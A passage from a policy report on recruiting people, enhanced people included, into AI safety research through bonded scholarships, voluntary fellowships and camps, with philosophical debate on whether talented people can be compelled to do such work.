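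The students had kept their side of the agreement, but the government had not provided the jobs it was training them for. The contract still made them pay if they couldn't find a job. The government had once shared this risk, since an early version of the service agreement released graduates if no federal position was available. Some current students want something similar, either a waiver for people who can't find a qualifying job or a rule that nobody gets a scholarship unless there is a job for them to fill.

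A philanthropy that offered safety scholarships would be more fragile than the American government. It might depend on one donor and a handful of institutes, and a student who signed at 18 would be relying on those institutes to still be hiring when she was 22 or 27. The philanthropy's simplest way to protect her would be to release her from the debt if it failed to offer her suitable work.

### A scholarship for AI and security

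Since 2026 the United States has had a scholarship with a service obligation that covers some work on AI safety. NSF expanded CyberCorps into CyberAICorps and announced the first awards, to 14 universities, in July, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards*.

Under the National Science Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity Education Innovation and Scholarship for Service*, undergraduates get a stipend of $27,000 a year and graduate students $37,000, plus tuition and $6,000 for books, travel and similar costs. Universities can train either security experts who use AI or AI experts who protect AI systems. Graduates must then work in the AI or cybersecurity mission of a government organisation for at least as long as the scholarship lasted.

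Some of these jobs will be safety work, because protecting an AI system from theft or sabotage can reduce the risk of catastrophe. But a graduate would also satisfy the contract with work unrelated to AI safety, such as using AI to spot fraudulent emails in a tax office, and might satisfy it by helping an agency build more capable AI.

### The 1958 Act

Congress took a looser approach in the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which funded education without assigning anyone a job. It passed the Act the year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The Act offered students cheap loans and told universities to give special consideration to those who were strong in science, mathematics, engineering or modern languages. It also paid for graduate fellowships, language centres and school equipment.

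It did reward one career, teaching. A borrower who taught full-time in a state school could have a tenth of the loan cancelled each year, up to half. People who chose other work repaid the loan at low interest, and nobody had to decide whether they had broken a promise.

American universities awarded about 9,000 doctorates in 1958 and about 30,000 in 1970. The Act probably contributed to the increase, but so did much higher government spending on research and a large rise in the number of young people going to university. The increase also doesn't show what the new graduates worked on. But when jobs for physicists became scarce around 1970, people who had held the Act's fellowships owed the government nothing if they couldn't find work in the field.

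The same approach would suit mathematics or computer science better than AI safety. Subsidising a broad field is easy to administer, but some of the graduates would go into capabilities research. A sponsor could narrow the subsidy by cancelling part of a student's debt for each year she worked in safety, as the Act did for teachers. Today's safety fellowships that require no later service also rely on people wanting to stay.

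### How many researchers a scholarship would add

A safety scholarship would deserve credit only for people who would not have gone into the field without it:

extra safety researchers = recipients × (share in safety work with the scheme − share who would have gone anyway)

Suppose a philanthropy gives 100 students $150,000 each. If the 71 per cent figure from medicine applies and the 29 students who don't serve repay in full, the philanthropy spends $10.65 million on the 71 who do. The values in the left-hand column of the table are invented because nobody has measured them.

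| Share who would have gone anyway | Extra safety researchers | Cost of each extra researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61 | About $175,000 |
| 40% | 31 | About $344,000 |
| 65% | 6 | About $1.8 million |

All three versions of the scheme would look equally successful in an annual report, because 71 out of 100 students would have kept their promise in each.

The philanthropy would be tempted to pick the most committed applicants, much as NSF requires its scholars to show commitment to a career in AI or cybersecurity. Committed students are more likely to serve, but also more likely to have gone into the field without help. Some CyberCorps scholars told CyberScoop that they had always hoped to work for the government, while others had not considered it until they needed money for their education. A scheme adds most when it recruits people like the second group, though they may also be the quickest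 to leave.

A philanthropy with more good applicants than scholarships could choose among them by lottery and compare the winners' careers with the losers'. Bärnighausen and Bloom found no health scheme that had done this. The lottery would be fair to applicants of similar merit, and after ten years the comparison would replace the guesses in the left-hand column with a measurement.

In the first section's calculation, 100 of the 2,000 enhanced people in technical research chose safety work. If a sponsor gave scholarships to 100 of the 2,000 at random and 71 served, the scheme would add about 66 safety researchers, for a total of about 166, because about five of the 100 would have gone into safety anyway. But the sponsor couldn't choose at random, because people with no interest in AI safety would mostly not apply. The 66 might also leave when their obligation ended.

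### The price of leaving and the pay elsewhere

A scholar who thinks only about money will compare what she owes with what she could earn by leaving. Once her obligation ends she can take the better-paid job for nothing, so only the years she still has to serve count:

break-even pay gap = sum owed ÷ years of service left

If she owes $150,000 and has two years left, another job would have to pay $75,000 a year more to cover the debt in that time. CyberCorps graduates with master's degrees earned an average of $83,357 from 2018 to 2023, so an offer of about $158,000 would be enough, ignoring interest and tax. If she kept only two-thirds of the extra pay after tax, the offer would have to be about $196,000.

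If an AI company offered her $300,000 a year, she would earn about $433,000 more over two years than in the government job, or about $289,000 more after tax. The salary and tax rate are assumptions. She could repay the $150,000 scholarship and still be about $139,000 better off. A penalty of three times the scholarship, like the harshest in medicine, would be $450,000 and should make her stay, unless the company paid it for her.

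CyberAICorps reduces the debt in proportion to the service completed, so after one of her two years she would owe $75,000 with one year left, and the break-even gap would be the same. If she owed the full $150,000 until her last day, leaving would become less attractive every month, but that rule would be harsh on someone who fell out with her supervisor after 23 months.

A very large penalty would also make it hard for people who turned out to be bad at research to leave, and it would deter unsure applicants, including some of the undecided students a scheme most needs. After what happened to CyberCorps, students would be right to ask what they would owe if the sponsor ran out of jobs.

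Even an effective penalty would only delay the scholar's choice. After two years she would be free to leave, the AI company would still pay more, and she would have more experience to offer. The sponsor would do better to use those years to make her want to stay, by giving her a good supervisor and a problem that suits her. It could also let her serve in a safety team at an AI company, which might close much of the pay gap, but it would then have to decide which jobs there counted as service.

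### What a contract would count as safety work

CyberCorps avoids most arguments about definitions by judging a job first by its employer. A cybersecurity job at a government agency normally counts toward the service obligation, and one at a contractor doesn't, even if the work is the same. The rule is crude, but students can usually tell whether a job qualifies.

A similar rule would work badly for AI safety, because companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do both alignment and capabilities research. A contract that excluded these companies would prevent scholars from joining some of the largest safety teams or studying the most advanced models from the inside. But if every job there counted as service, a scholar could spend her whole service period making AI more capable.

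The contract could look at the work instead, but many jobs serve both purposes:

| Job | Why it might count | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | It helps the model do what people intend | It also makes the model a better product |
| Testing whether a model can break into computers | It warns of a danger | Developers can use the same test to improve the skill |
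| Preventing theft of a model | It keeps the model from people who might misuse it | It also protects the company's lead over its competitors |
| Building an AI system that does alignment research | It might solve problems that people can't | The same system could speed up capabilities research |

OpenAI hopes to build a system like the last of these. A sponsor who feared such a system could in good faith refuse to pay for work on it, even if the employee doing that work sincerely claimed it was safety work.

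A contract can't easily define safety work by its purpose either, because a sponsor can't inspect a scholar's intentions, and her employer's intentions may differ from hers. Her duties may also change. CyberCorps students told CyberScoop that agencies had moved some of their peers from cybersecurity to immigration work during internships. A company could just as easily borrow people from its safety team to launch a product, and confidentiality rules might stop them from telling the sponsor.

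A sponsor could reduce these disputes by approving a written job description before the scholar accepted the job. The approval would have to last for the whole obligation, even if the sponsor later changed its mind about which research was useful. If the employer changed the scholar's duties, she would tell the sponsor as much as confidentiality allowed and have several months to find another post without owing anything. Someone other than the sponsor should decide disputed cases, because a sponsor that gets its money back when it rejects a job has a reason to reject it.

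Sponsors would still differ on which jobs satisfy the obligation. A sponsor who agrees with Benson-Tilsen that alignment mainly lacks difficult new ideas might approve a job in theoretical mathematics and reject one testing a company's next chatbot. A government worried about cyberattacks might do the opposite. A student should be able to see each sponsor's list of approved jobs before she signs, because she would learn more from it about her next few years than from the words "AI safety" on the application form.

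## Whether talented adults owe society particular work

Even if an enhanced woman of 27 never signed a service contract, some people may think she ought to work on AI safety because few others could do it or because somebody paid for her enhancement. Philosophers have argued about duties like this mostly with doctors in mind. Whether she has such a duty depends partly on what others would do about it. They could try to persuade her, pay her, hold her to any contract she signed as an adult, or compel her, and a reason that justifies persuading her may not justify compelling her.

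### A rescue that takes decades

The philosopher Peter Singer imagined someone walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Almost everyone agrees that the passer-by should rescue the child, even if it ruins her clothes. If the advocates of enhancement are right about AI, an enhanced mathematician is in a similar position, except that everyone's life is at risk.

A researcher's tiny chance of making the difference doesn't by itself remove any duty she has to do the work. As a made-up example, suppose 1,000 researchers together raise humanity's chance of survival by one percentage point. Each then adds one chance in 100,000, which would save 80,000 lives on average in a population of eight billion.

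The passer-by can see the drowning child, though, and knows that wading in will help. The mathematician has to rely on disputed arguments about a harm that hasn't happened yet, and her work might speed up the AI systems she was trying to make safe. She might also have to give up far more than a set of clothes, depending on what she wants to do. If she loves mathematics and doesn't much care what she applies it to, she may give up very little by working on safety, and it seems fair to tell her that she should do it. But if she wants to be a cellist, she would have to give up the life she wants, and few people think a duty of rescue demands that much.

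### Debts for a gift she never asked for

The philosopher Gillian Brock defends compulsory service for doctors whom poor countries have trained at public expense. Kollar (2016) explains in *The Distinction Between Taxation and Public Service in the Debate on Emigration* that Brock thinks skilled professionals build up debts to their society, which they normally repay by being productive members of it. A government that had paid for a child's enhancement might claim the same kind of debt.

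Robert Nozick, an American libertarian philosopher, gave a well-known reply to arguments like this. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system and take turns running it, each giving up one day a year to play records and tell stories. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn. Nozick thought you don't have to give up your day, because you never agreed to the arrangement. An enhanced person has an even better excuse, because she was an embryo and could not have refused the enhancement, whereas you could have shut your window and the doctor chose to apply to medical school.

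The reply isn't quite decisive. Everyone receives police protection and vaccinations as an infant, and most people think adults should pay taxes for such things whether or not they asked for them. Some philosophers hold that a benefit can create an obligation if practically anyone would want it, and greater intelligence may qualify. But everybody owes this sort of debt, and people pay it in money. If a state spent $30,000 on her enhancement, and she earned $20,000 a year more as a result and paid 30 per cent tax on the difference, she would have repaid it in five years, even if she worked as a dentist. (These figures are invented too.)

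Kollar also distinguishes skills from the people who have them. A society that trains a surgeon has invested in her skills and might claim a return on them, but the surgeon herself is not a community investment. Enhancing someone before birth is much closer to investing in the person than medical school is. However, parents currently pay for enhancement, so no state is owed a return on it.

### Who may decide what a talent is for

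John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) still dominates this debate, held that nobody deserves the talents they were born with. He proposed treating the distribution of talents as a common asset, so that gifted people may earn more only under institutions that also benefit the worst off. He later clarified that the common asset is the fact that people's talents differ, not the talents themselves, so on his view society does not own a mathematician's mind. He also insisted on free choice of occupation.

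The two ideas are compatible if the right to control a talent is separate from the right to the income it earns. Kollar describes the usual liberal view, in which a person has a nearly exclusive right to control how she uses her talents but a much weaker right to the income, since her earnings depend on other people's cooperation. A Rawlsian state could therefore tax an enhanced programmer heavily without being entitled to tell her what to program. Brock thinks that people with greater capacity should contribute more. Kollar replies that, on Rawls's account, talented people don't owe more just because they are talented, and they may expect higher rewards if the institutions are fair.

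Ronald Dworkin, another American philosopher, showed what could happen if society did treat talent as a resource to divide. He imagined shipwreck survivors who share out an island by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. Suppose they also auction their labour. If everyone has 100 shells and one woman's work is worth 1,000 to the others, they will bid far more for her time than she can pay. If she borrows to buy it back, she has to spend her life at her most profitable work to repay the loan. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2021) gives the example of a productive programmer who would rather be a philosopher but could not afford to be. Someone with no unusual gifts could buy his own time cheaply and do as he liked with it.

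Dworkin called this the slavery of the talented, and rejected the labour auction because of it. He preferred taxes modelled on the insurance people would have bought against lacking talent if they had not known what talents they would have. In *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004), Miriam Cohen Christofidis disputes that the auction would enslave the talented in particular, and argues that Dworkin left its details too vague. But the auction does illustrate a danger for enhanced people, because if the public came to believe that one woman could stop AI from killing them, they would bid nearly everything they had for her labour.

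Nozick went furthest in the other direction. He held that people own themselves, and that taxing their earnings to help others is on a par with forced labour, because it takes the product of hours they worked. His view would rule out compulsory safety work. But he also thought a free society would let a person sell herself into slavery, so the cellist could bind herself to safety work by contract.

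### The doctor who would rather garden

G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher at Oxford, thought that talented people often have a duty to do useful work, but that the state shouldn't enforce it. His example is a woman who could be a doctor or a gardener. In the Crooked Timber post *Lewd and Prude, the Scalpel or the Hoe*, she would garden for £20,000 a year but needs £50,000 to switch to medicine, where she would do much more good.

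Society seems to have three options when a woman could be a doctor but would rather be a gardener at the same pay. It can pay £20,000 for either job and let her choose, so that she gardens and the sick go without her care. It can pay her £50,000 to be a doctor and accept the inequality, or it can force her to be a doctor for £20,000. Cohen's solution is that she should freely choose medicine at £20,000. According to Berkey's *Productive Justice* (2026), Cohen assumes that she would still enjoy being a doctor more than most people enjoy their jobs. Her duty to do the useful work applies only if it leaves her no worse off than other people.

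If the enhanced mathematician would have a good life in alignment research and a slightly better one designing games, Cohen would say she ought to do alignment research without holding out for a higher salary. If alignment research would make her miserable, he would not expect her to do it. He would also have to ask whether the research was likely to do any good, which is harder to judge for alignment than for medicine.

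Critics have attacked the view. Casal's *Occupational Choice and the Egalitarian Ethos* (2013) argues that a society whose members all believed in such duties could threaten a person's autonomy over her work even if she remained legally free to choose it. An enhanced girl, for instance, might feel unable to become a cellist if everyone she had ever met considered that a betrayal of humankind. Mackay's *Incentive Inequalities and Freedom of Occupational Choice* (2015) also defends Rawls's citizens against Cohen.

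Fabre (2010), in *Distributive Justice and Freedom*, thinks Cohen's willingness to tax talented people by force for the sake of the poor undermines his arguments against forcing them to work. But Otsuka's *Freedom of occupational choice* explains Cohen's reason for treating taxation and forced work differently. To assign jobs fairly, the state would have to find out how much each person liked or disliked different kinds of work, which he thought too invasive. It would also be hard, since anyone who wanted to avoid the work could say that she hated it.

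Berkey reports that some philosophers think people should generally do whatever work the market pays most for, because the price measures the work's value to society. An enhanced programmer who followed that rule would probably end up in capabilities research instead of safety research. Critics point out that the rule overlooks unpaid care work, which is plainly valuable. It would also undervalue safety research if most of the people that research would protect never pay for it.

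### Stanczyk's case for limiting the choice

Lucas Stanczyk argues that the state may sometimes do more than tax and persuade. His paper "Productive Justice" (2012), which Berkey summarises, says that most liberals hold three beliefs that can't all be true:

1. People do nothing unjust by choosing any legal job they like.
2. The state may not assign people to jobs, except to protect basic liberties, as with military conscription.
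3. Justice requires a society to provide certain services, such as basic medical care.

Suppose a poor region has no doctors because none will go there. If the doctors aren't to blame (the first belief) and the state may not send them (the second), then nobody has failed in a duty, and it is hard to see how the lack of care can be an injustice (the third). Higher pay sometimes solves the problem, but a poor country may not be able to match foreign salaries, and some jobs may attract too few people however much they pay.

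Stanczyk gives up the second belief. He would let states restrict emigration for a time, or require doctors to work where patients need them in return for their training, if the burdens are fairly shared. *From Each* (2012), his dissertation, argues more generally that a just state may sometimes assign people to urgent jobs. He denies that compulsory medical service takes away free choice of occupation, since anyone who wants to avoid it can choose another profession.

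Berkey objects that letting people avoid compulsory service by choosing another occupation can leave a country short of doctors. Suppose a country needs 1,000 new doctors a year and trains that many, but too few will work in poor regions. If it imposes two years of compulsory service and 200 students choose other careers as a result, it will have only 800 new doctors a year and still be unable to treat everybody. To be sure of enough doctors, it would have to conscript people into medical school, which would end free choice of occupation. Berkey would sooner give up the first belief and say that people can have a duty to do needed work voluntarily. He finds it strange to think that the state may force someone into a career she had no duty to choose.

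Being able to avoid compulsory work matters even more for enhanced people. A state could require two years of safety work from everyone who takes a publicly funded doctorate in machine learning, and a student who disliked that could study law instead. If the state based the requirement on her genome, she could do nothing to avoid it. Stanczyk's defence of compulsory service applies to a requirement based on the doctorate, but not to one based on a genome.

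### Rural doctors and conscripts

Several countries compel doctors to work where there are too few of them. The Indian state has proposed compulsory rural service to meet its obligations to the poor, and many medical students call it conscripted labour. *Delivering the Right to Health to the Rural Sector* (2016) weighs the students' constitutional freedom to practise a profession against the public subsidy for their education. Turkish governments have repeatedly passed compulsory service laws because doctors cluster in the western cities. Cörüt finds in *Turkish Nationalism, Egalitarianism, and Social Policy* that legislators debated these laws partly in terms of the unity of the Turkish nation. A government that drafted AI researchers would probably also have national purposes in mind.

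Philosophers disagree about how bad things must be before a state may make skilled workers stay. Michael Blake, Brock's co-author and opponent in the book *Debating Brain Drain*, would allow it only in an emergency. Donoso and Mancilla argue that liberal principles sometimes not only permit but require developing states to keep health workers from leaving. Kollar, whose view falls between these, would accept a short period of compulsory service if a country is desperately short of an essential skill, incentives have failed, and the doctor can still lead a reasonably autonomous life. She might accept one year in Sierra Leone but would reject 20 years in South Africa.

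Safety research fails this test at present. A state could hardly say that incentives had failed before it had seriously tried to recruit volunteers. A doctor can treat thousands of patients in a year or two, but that may be too short for a researcher to make progress on alignment, and a longer draft would take up much more of her life. Sager's *Productive justice and compulsory service* (2016) adds that the case for compelling doctors depends on the compulsion reducing the shortage, and nobody has shown that compelled researchers would have good ideas about alignment.

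Brock compares compulsory medical service to jury duty. In *How should poor developing states blend concern for citizens’ needs, liberties, rights* (2016), she points out that many liberal states already make citizens put their jobs and plans aside for jury service because other people have a right to a fair trial. But jurors come from the whole adult population and usually finish within weeks, so the comparison supports a short, widely shared duty much better than it supports a career for a selected few.

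Military conscription is a harder test for anyone who rejects compulsion, because it can last years and get people killed. Rawls allowed it only to defend liberty itself. If uncontrolled AI could kill everyone, it would threaten liberty at least as much as an invading army would. However, armies know how to use reluctant conscripts, while AI safety projects may not know how to use reluctant researchers. People under attack also seldom disagree about whether there is a war, but people do disagree about whether AI is an emergency. Blake's emergency condition would not settle that disagreement. Kollar's *What is wrong with the emergency justification of compulsory medical service?* (2017) argues that Blake's idea of an emergency is vague, and a government could use a vague idea to justify compulsion through decades of AI development.

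Drafting people for their skills has a precedent. In 1950, during the Korean War, the United States began drafting doctors, starting with those who had trained at government expense or been deferred to study during World War II and had served little since. They were liable because of their profession and past service, not from birth. A comparable law for AI might require the few engineers who understood a dangerous system to help shut it down in a sudden crisis. Their service would last weeks, the task would be clear, and the law would apply whether or not their parents had chosen their embryos.

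### A promise made at 18

A contract might avoid these difficulties, because the adult has agreed to it. Brock and Blake both accept that a student may bind herself to a period of service in return for her education, if she had other reasonable options. Stanczyk's *Managing skilled migration* (2016) disagrees with them, arguing that freedom of movement is a basic liberty that nobody can sign away. If you freely signed a contract to stay in Stanczyk's house in Massachusetts for two years and then wanted to leave, the police may not keep you there. Schemes that withhold a doctor's diploma until she has served restrict the same liberty, because she can't get work abroad without it. Stanczyk doesn't conclude that these schemes are always wrong, but he argues that her signature can't justify them.

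He suggests that the justification would have to come from other people's basic needs, since people can't make much use of their liberties until those needs are met. But a patient with failing kidneys has a basic need too, and no liberal state may take someone else's kidney to meet it, so he asks why a state may take a year of a doctor's work. Brock thinks it is reasonable to ask for a one-year delay from someone whom taxpayers have trained, and that the kidney case can be set aside for now because poor countries are struggling to provide much simpler care.

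Brock and her critics disagree less than it seems about contracts that people can buy their way out of. Luara Ferracioli, one of those critics, imagines a 26-year-old in Malawi who wants to work in her father's restaurant, but officials guard the door because she signed a contract at 18 to work as a doctor. Brock replies that she would never allow this and would enforce such contracts more flexibly, for example by letting people buy them out. A safety scholar who can leave by repaying her scholarship keeps the freedom to move and change jobs, as long as she can afford the repayment. In *The right to exit and skilled labour emigration*, Yuksekdag (2019) argues that even a voluntary contract is binding only if it takes into account why people value being able to leave. A penalty of three times the scholarship would probably fail that test for a student with no savings.

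An enhanced 18-year-old who signs an agreement to work in AI safety research may not be choosing freely. If her parents have told her since childhood that she was born for this work, she may sign because she can't face disappointing them. If they also refuse to pay for any other degree, she has very little choice. People her age can vote and marry, and Brock notes that students routinely take on enormous loans at that age, but a loan lets the borrower change her mind about what to study. Stanczyk objects to schemes that in effect bind only students poor enough to need the money, and the same objection could apply to a scheme that binds students with determined parents.

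In *Lancashire Loans v Black*, a similar English case from the 1930s, a young married woman had signed an agreement with moneylenders to help with her mother's debts. The Court of Appeal set it aside because she had acted under her mother's influence, although she no longer lived at home. A sponsor who recruited the children of committed safety advocates would be wise to guard against the same kind of influence. It could interview each student without her parents and pay for independent advice. It could also fund the first year or two of her degree with no obligation, and ask for her signature only after she had tried some research. If she still wanted to sign at 20 or 21, her consent would mean much more. A contract signed at 18 without any of these precautions might justify asking for the money back on easy terms, but little else.

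### How far each argument reaches

None of these philosophers would object to honest persuasion, though Casal's argument suggests that persuasion can become so intense that a person is no longer really free to refuse. The table covers the other three acts. Some entries are inferences, since none of the philosophers in it was writing about AI safety.

| | Paying her more | Holding her to an adult contract | Compelling her |
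|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Yes, but not with redistributive taxes | Yes, even on harsh terms | No |
| Rawls | Yes, if the inequality also benefits the worst off | She may owe money, but can't sign away a basic liberty | Only to defend liberty itself |
| Cohen | The state may, but she shouldn't need it | Probably repayment only | No |
| Stanczyk | Yes, where the state can afford it | Only if an urgent need justifies it, since consent is not enough | Sometimes, if the burdens are fair |

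The duty of rescue gives others a reason to persuade her to do the work, and to pay her if it requires a large sacrifice. It could justify compelling her only in something like the short emergency described above. The debt for her enhancement justifies taxing her, which the state would do anyway.

### Enhanced people and everyone else

A duty of rescue depends on what a person can do, not on how she gained the ability. If an enhanced mathematician ought to work on alignment, so should an equally gifted mathematician who was not enhanced. Rawls's argument also applies equally to both, because neither deserves her talent. Only the argument from debt distinguishes between them, and it is the weakest of the three.

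A state that drafted only enhanced people would also mostly pick the wrong people. Suppose that, of a million people born in the same year, 10,000 were selected as embryos and have an average IQ of 107, the best case Nucleus's figures allow. If IQs are spread equally widely in both groups, about 57 of the enhanced people will have IQs above 145, as will about 1,340 of the others. A state that wanted everyone above 145 and relied on embryo records would miss 96 per cent of them and draft more than 9,900 people who didn't qualify. Much stronger enhancement would make the records more useful, but an examination would still be more accurate.

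Such a draft would also make enhanced people a lower class of citizen, because something their parents did would give them a duty that others don't have. They might become a higher class at the same time, if the state gave them the best schools and large budgets and the public came to think of them as its protectors. The Ottoman sultans ran a system that did both. Their officials took boys from Christian villages, converted them to Islam and trained them for the army and the palace. Some rose to grand vizier, the most powerful office under the sultan, but were still legally his slaves.

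A state could avoid both results by never asking who was enhanced. If it needed safety researchers badly enough to offer bonded scholarships or, in a crisis, to conscript people, it could choose them by their training and demonstrated ability. Enhanced people would then compete for the same places as everyone else and have the same right to turn them down.

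## Voluntary recruitment into AI safety research

Nearly everyone who works on AI safety today chose the field freely, without owing anyone service. The number of people working full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding* by 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit. 80,000 Hours credits some of this growth to public interest in AI and much of it to deliberate recruitment through courses, camps, fellowships and grants, though it is not neutral because it does this kind of recruiting itself. Nobody set up these programmes for enhanced people, but an enhanced person growing up now would be more likely to meet one of them than a recruiter looking for her in particular.

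### Fellowships and grants for adults

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) began as a part-time project of some Stanford students and now places about 120 fellows at a time with around 100 mentors for 10 to 12 weeks of research. It accepts people at many career stages. The current cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December 2026, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*. MATS had 527 alumni when it advertised that cohort. *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* (2026) offers fellows in the next cohort $6,400 a month, free housing, meals and travel, and up to $16,000 a month for computing.

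About 2,200 people applied for the 120 places in summer 2026, as MATS explains in an analysis of its own selection. An AI model removed applicants who were clearly too weak and scored the rest, and about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. For research based on experiments, the score was

0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Mathematics made up 7 per cent of the total score, while machine-learning and software engineering together made up 28 per cent. MATS also cut the research score by up to 40 per cent if an applicant's experience had little to do with the project she wanted. These criteria are sensible for finding people who can be productive in ten weeks, but they favour those who already have relevant experience, and capabilities teams want the same engineers. An enhanced mathematician who had never trained a model would do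 better to apply for the separate theory track.

Grants to individuals are a looser arrangement. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. Its career grants have paid for degrees, internships and months of private study, for people at any career stage. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), by Asya Bergal, who works on the team responsible, includes accounts from people who received such money. Her colleague Julian Hazell thinks he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but that a career grant and a fellowship got him there much faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who had a grant from another fund, told her it left him with "no excuse anymore", because he no longer had to worry about whether the work was financially responsible. He then went through MATS and founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for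 deception. Bergal's team gave away more than $150 million in 2025, presumably most of it to organisations.

### Where MATS alumni work

Early in 2026, MATS announced that 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security, and that 10 per cent had co-founded safety start-ups. By autumn, it reported 75 per cent for alumni who finished before 2026. The newer figure includes another year of graduates, some of whom may still be studying or looking for work, so it doesn't show that older alumni have been leaving.

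MATS also surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, published a few months later, counts 446 fellows, so the survey lacks responses from more than 70 per cent of them. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer. Its analysis is also inconsistent, since the table puts at least 83 per cent of each recent cohort's respondents at safety organisations, while the summary below it gives 50 to 80 per cent or more.

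The number of alumni who went to build AI systems matters more for this report. One person looked up more than 600 alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS, and estimated that about 4.5 per cent, or around 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. The count was quick and relied on AI tools and a good deal of personal judgement, and some of the 30 may do neither safety nor capabilities research. If the estimate is even roughly right, few fellows go on to build AI systems. This is weak evidence about enhanced people in general, because fellows had already applied to a safety programme, and most people who would rather build AI would not have applied.

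We can't tell how many of the fellows would have gone into safety work without MATS. Asked in the survey how the programme had helped, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from a mentor. All of these would also help someone already heading for the field. MATS could get a better answer from its own records by comparing the last applicants to receive offers from each mentor with the first on the waiting list.

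80,000 Hours reports that BlueDot Impact's courses on AI safety have reached over 7,000 people, and that almost 1,000 of them now work on safety full-time. It has to guess how many of them the courses added to the field. On the assumption that the courses made each of them 10 per cent more likely to join, the courses account for nearly 100 careers. The figure of nearly 1,000 is also hard to reconcile with a field of just over 1,000 people in 2025, unless almost everybody in it took a BlueDot course or the two counts define safety work differently.

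### Camps for gifted teenagers

Some programmes reach people before university. The Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition (SPARC) has taken about 30 students a year since 2012, mostly from high schools. An alumnus writes in *SPARC applications are now live* that people around the Center for Applied Rationality started it to interest mathematics students in AI alignment and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with money and careers. SPARC has since broadened, and its 2026 appeal for funds lists classes in topology and statistics, a class on markets taught by a former trader, and AI safety classes taught by people who have worked at MATS and BlueDot. Its guest speakers come from Anthropic and the hedge fund Citadel, among others.

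SPARC, a ten-day camp, is free to students and costs $100,000 to $150,000 a year to run. Quantitative trading firms had given $120,000, presumably because they hope to hire some of the students, and the organisers would rather not depend on them alone. A student could leave wanting to work on alignment, build AI or trade shares, and wouldn't have to explain the choice to anyone.

Its European counterpart, ESPR, is for mathematically talented students aged 16 to 19. The camp has about 30 students and a dozen staff, and 2026 is its ninth edition, according to its *FAQ*. The same team runs PAIR, a camp about AI and reasoning for ages 16 to 21, and both are free, according to *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*. Open Philanthropy had given ESPR $510,000 by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality*.

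Neel Nanda, who now studies the inner workings of AI models at Google DeepMind, went to ESPR at 17 or 18. He told Bergal that it gave him ideas about ambition and clearer thinking and introduced him to people in the community. He still expected to go into finance, so a study that stopped following him at the end of the camp would have missed his later move into AI safety. At Cambridge he made friends in the effective altruism group and had a careers call with 80,000 Hours. After graduating in 2020, he nearly accepted a job at Jane Street, a trading firm, before deciding to spend a year on AI safety internships.

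### The Atlas Fellowship

Atlas offered teenagers much more money. Its launch announcement, *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022), promised $50,000 each to about 100 students aged 14 to 19, plus a free summer programme. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had each given Atlas $5 million, according to EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*. Atlas held five 11-day programmes that year for 111 fellows from 18 countries. The $10 million comes to about $90,000 per fellow, compared with at most $5,000 per student at SPARC, though Atlas may not have spent it all that year.

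FTX, one of Atlas's two main funders, collapsed in November 2022. Atlas cut the scholarship to $10,000 the next year and closed in November 2023. In Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), co-founder Jonas Vollmer wrote that he had hoped to reach hundreds of students a year, but that the funding landscape had changed. He doesn't mention FTX, though its collapse must have hurt Atlas's finances. He also said that Atlas had been less successful than he had hoped at getting young people to pursue ambitious projects, and that he and other staff thought they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

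### What researchers say brought them in

In 2023 Coefficient Giving, then still Open Philanthropy, surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks, mainly from AI, or seemed likely to. It asked them to list the four most important influences on their careers, without giving them options to choose from. Bergal reports these answers, among others:

| Influence | People who listed it | Share |
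|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| ESPR | 7 | 2% |
| Atlas | 6 | 2% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

Sixty per cent listed something that her team was funding. Bergal points out that the team found some respondents through organisations of this kind, and that respondents may have thought of the funder's projects because the funder was asking. The answers mostly describe influences from 2020 to 2022, when MATS was new. They also come only from people who stayed, so they leave out anyone who attended a university group, disliked it and took up another career.

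The camps' low numbers are less disappointing given how small the camps are. If ESPR had about 180 alumni by 2023, the seven people who named it would be about 4 per cent of them, assuming all seven were students there. Aric Floyd, who now presents videos about AI, taught at Atlas, and others may have listed a camp because they worked for it.

The published results don't include the age at which people became interested, but nine people told Bergal their stories. Nanda found effective altruism at 14 through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and Ryan Kidd, who directs MATS, read the same book in high school. But most of the nine describe taking up AI safety seriously at university or later, usually after meeting people who already worked on it. Bergal chose them because she admires their work, so their stories can't show how often people with an early interest never enter the field.

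### Growing up near inventors

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019) provides better evidence that early exposure affects careers. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked patent records to tax records to trace where 1.2 million inventors came from and what their parents earned. Children of the richest 1 per cent were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-average incomes. Among pupils in New York City, mathematics scores from about the age of eight explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between rich and poor.

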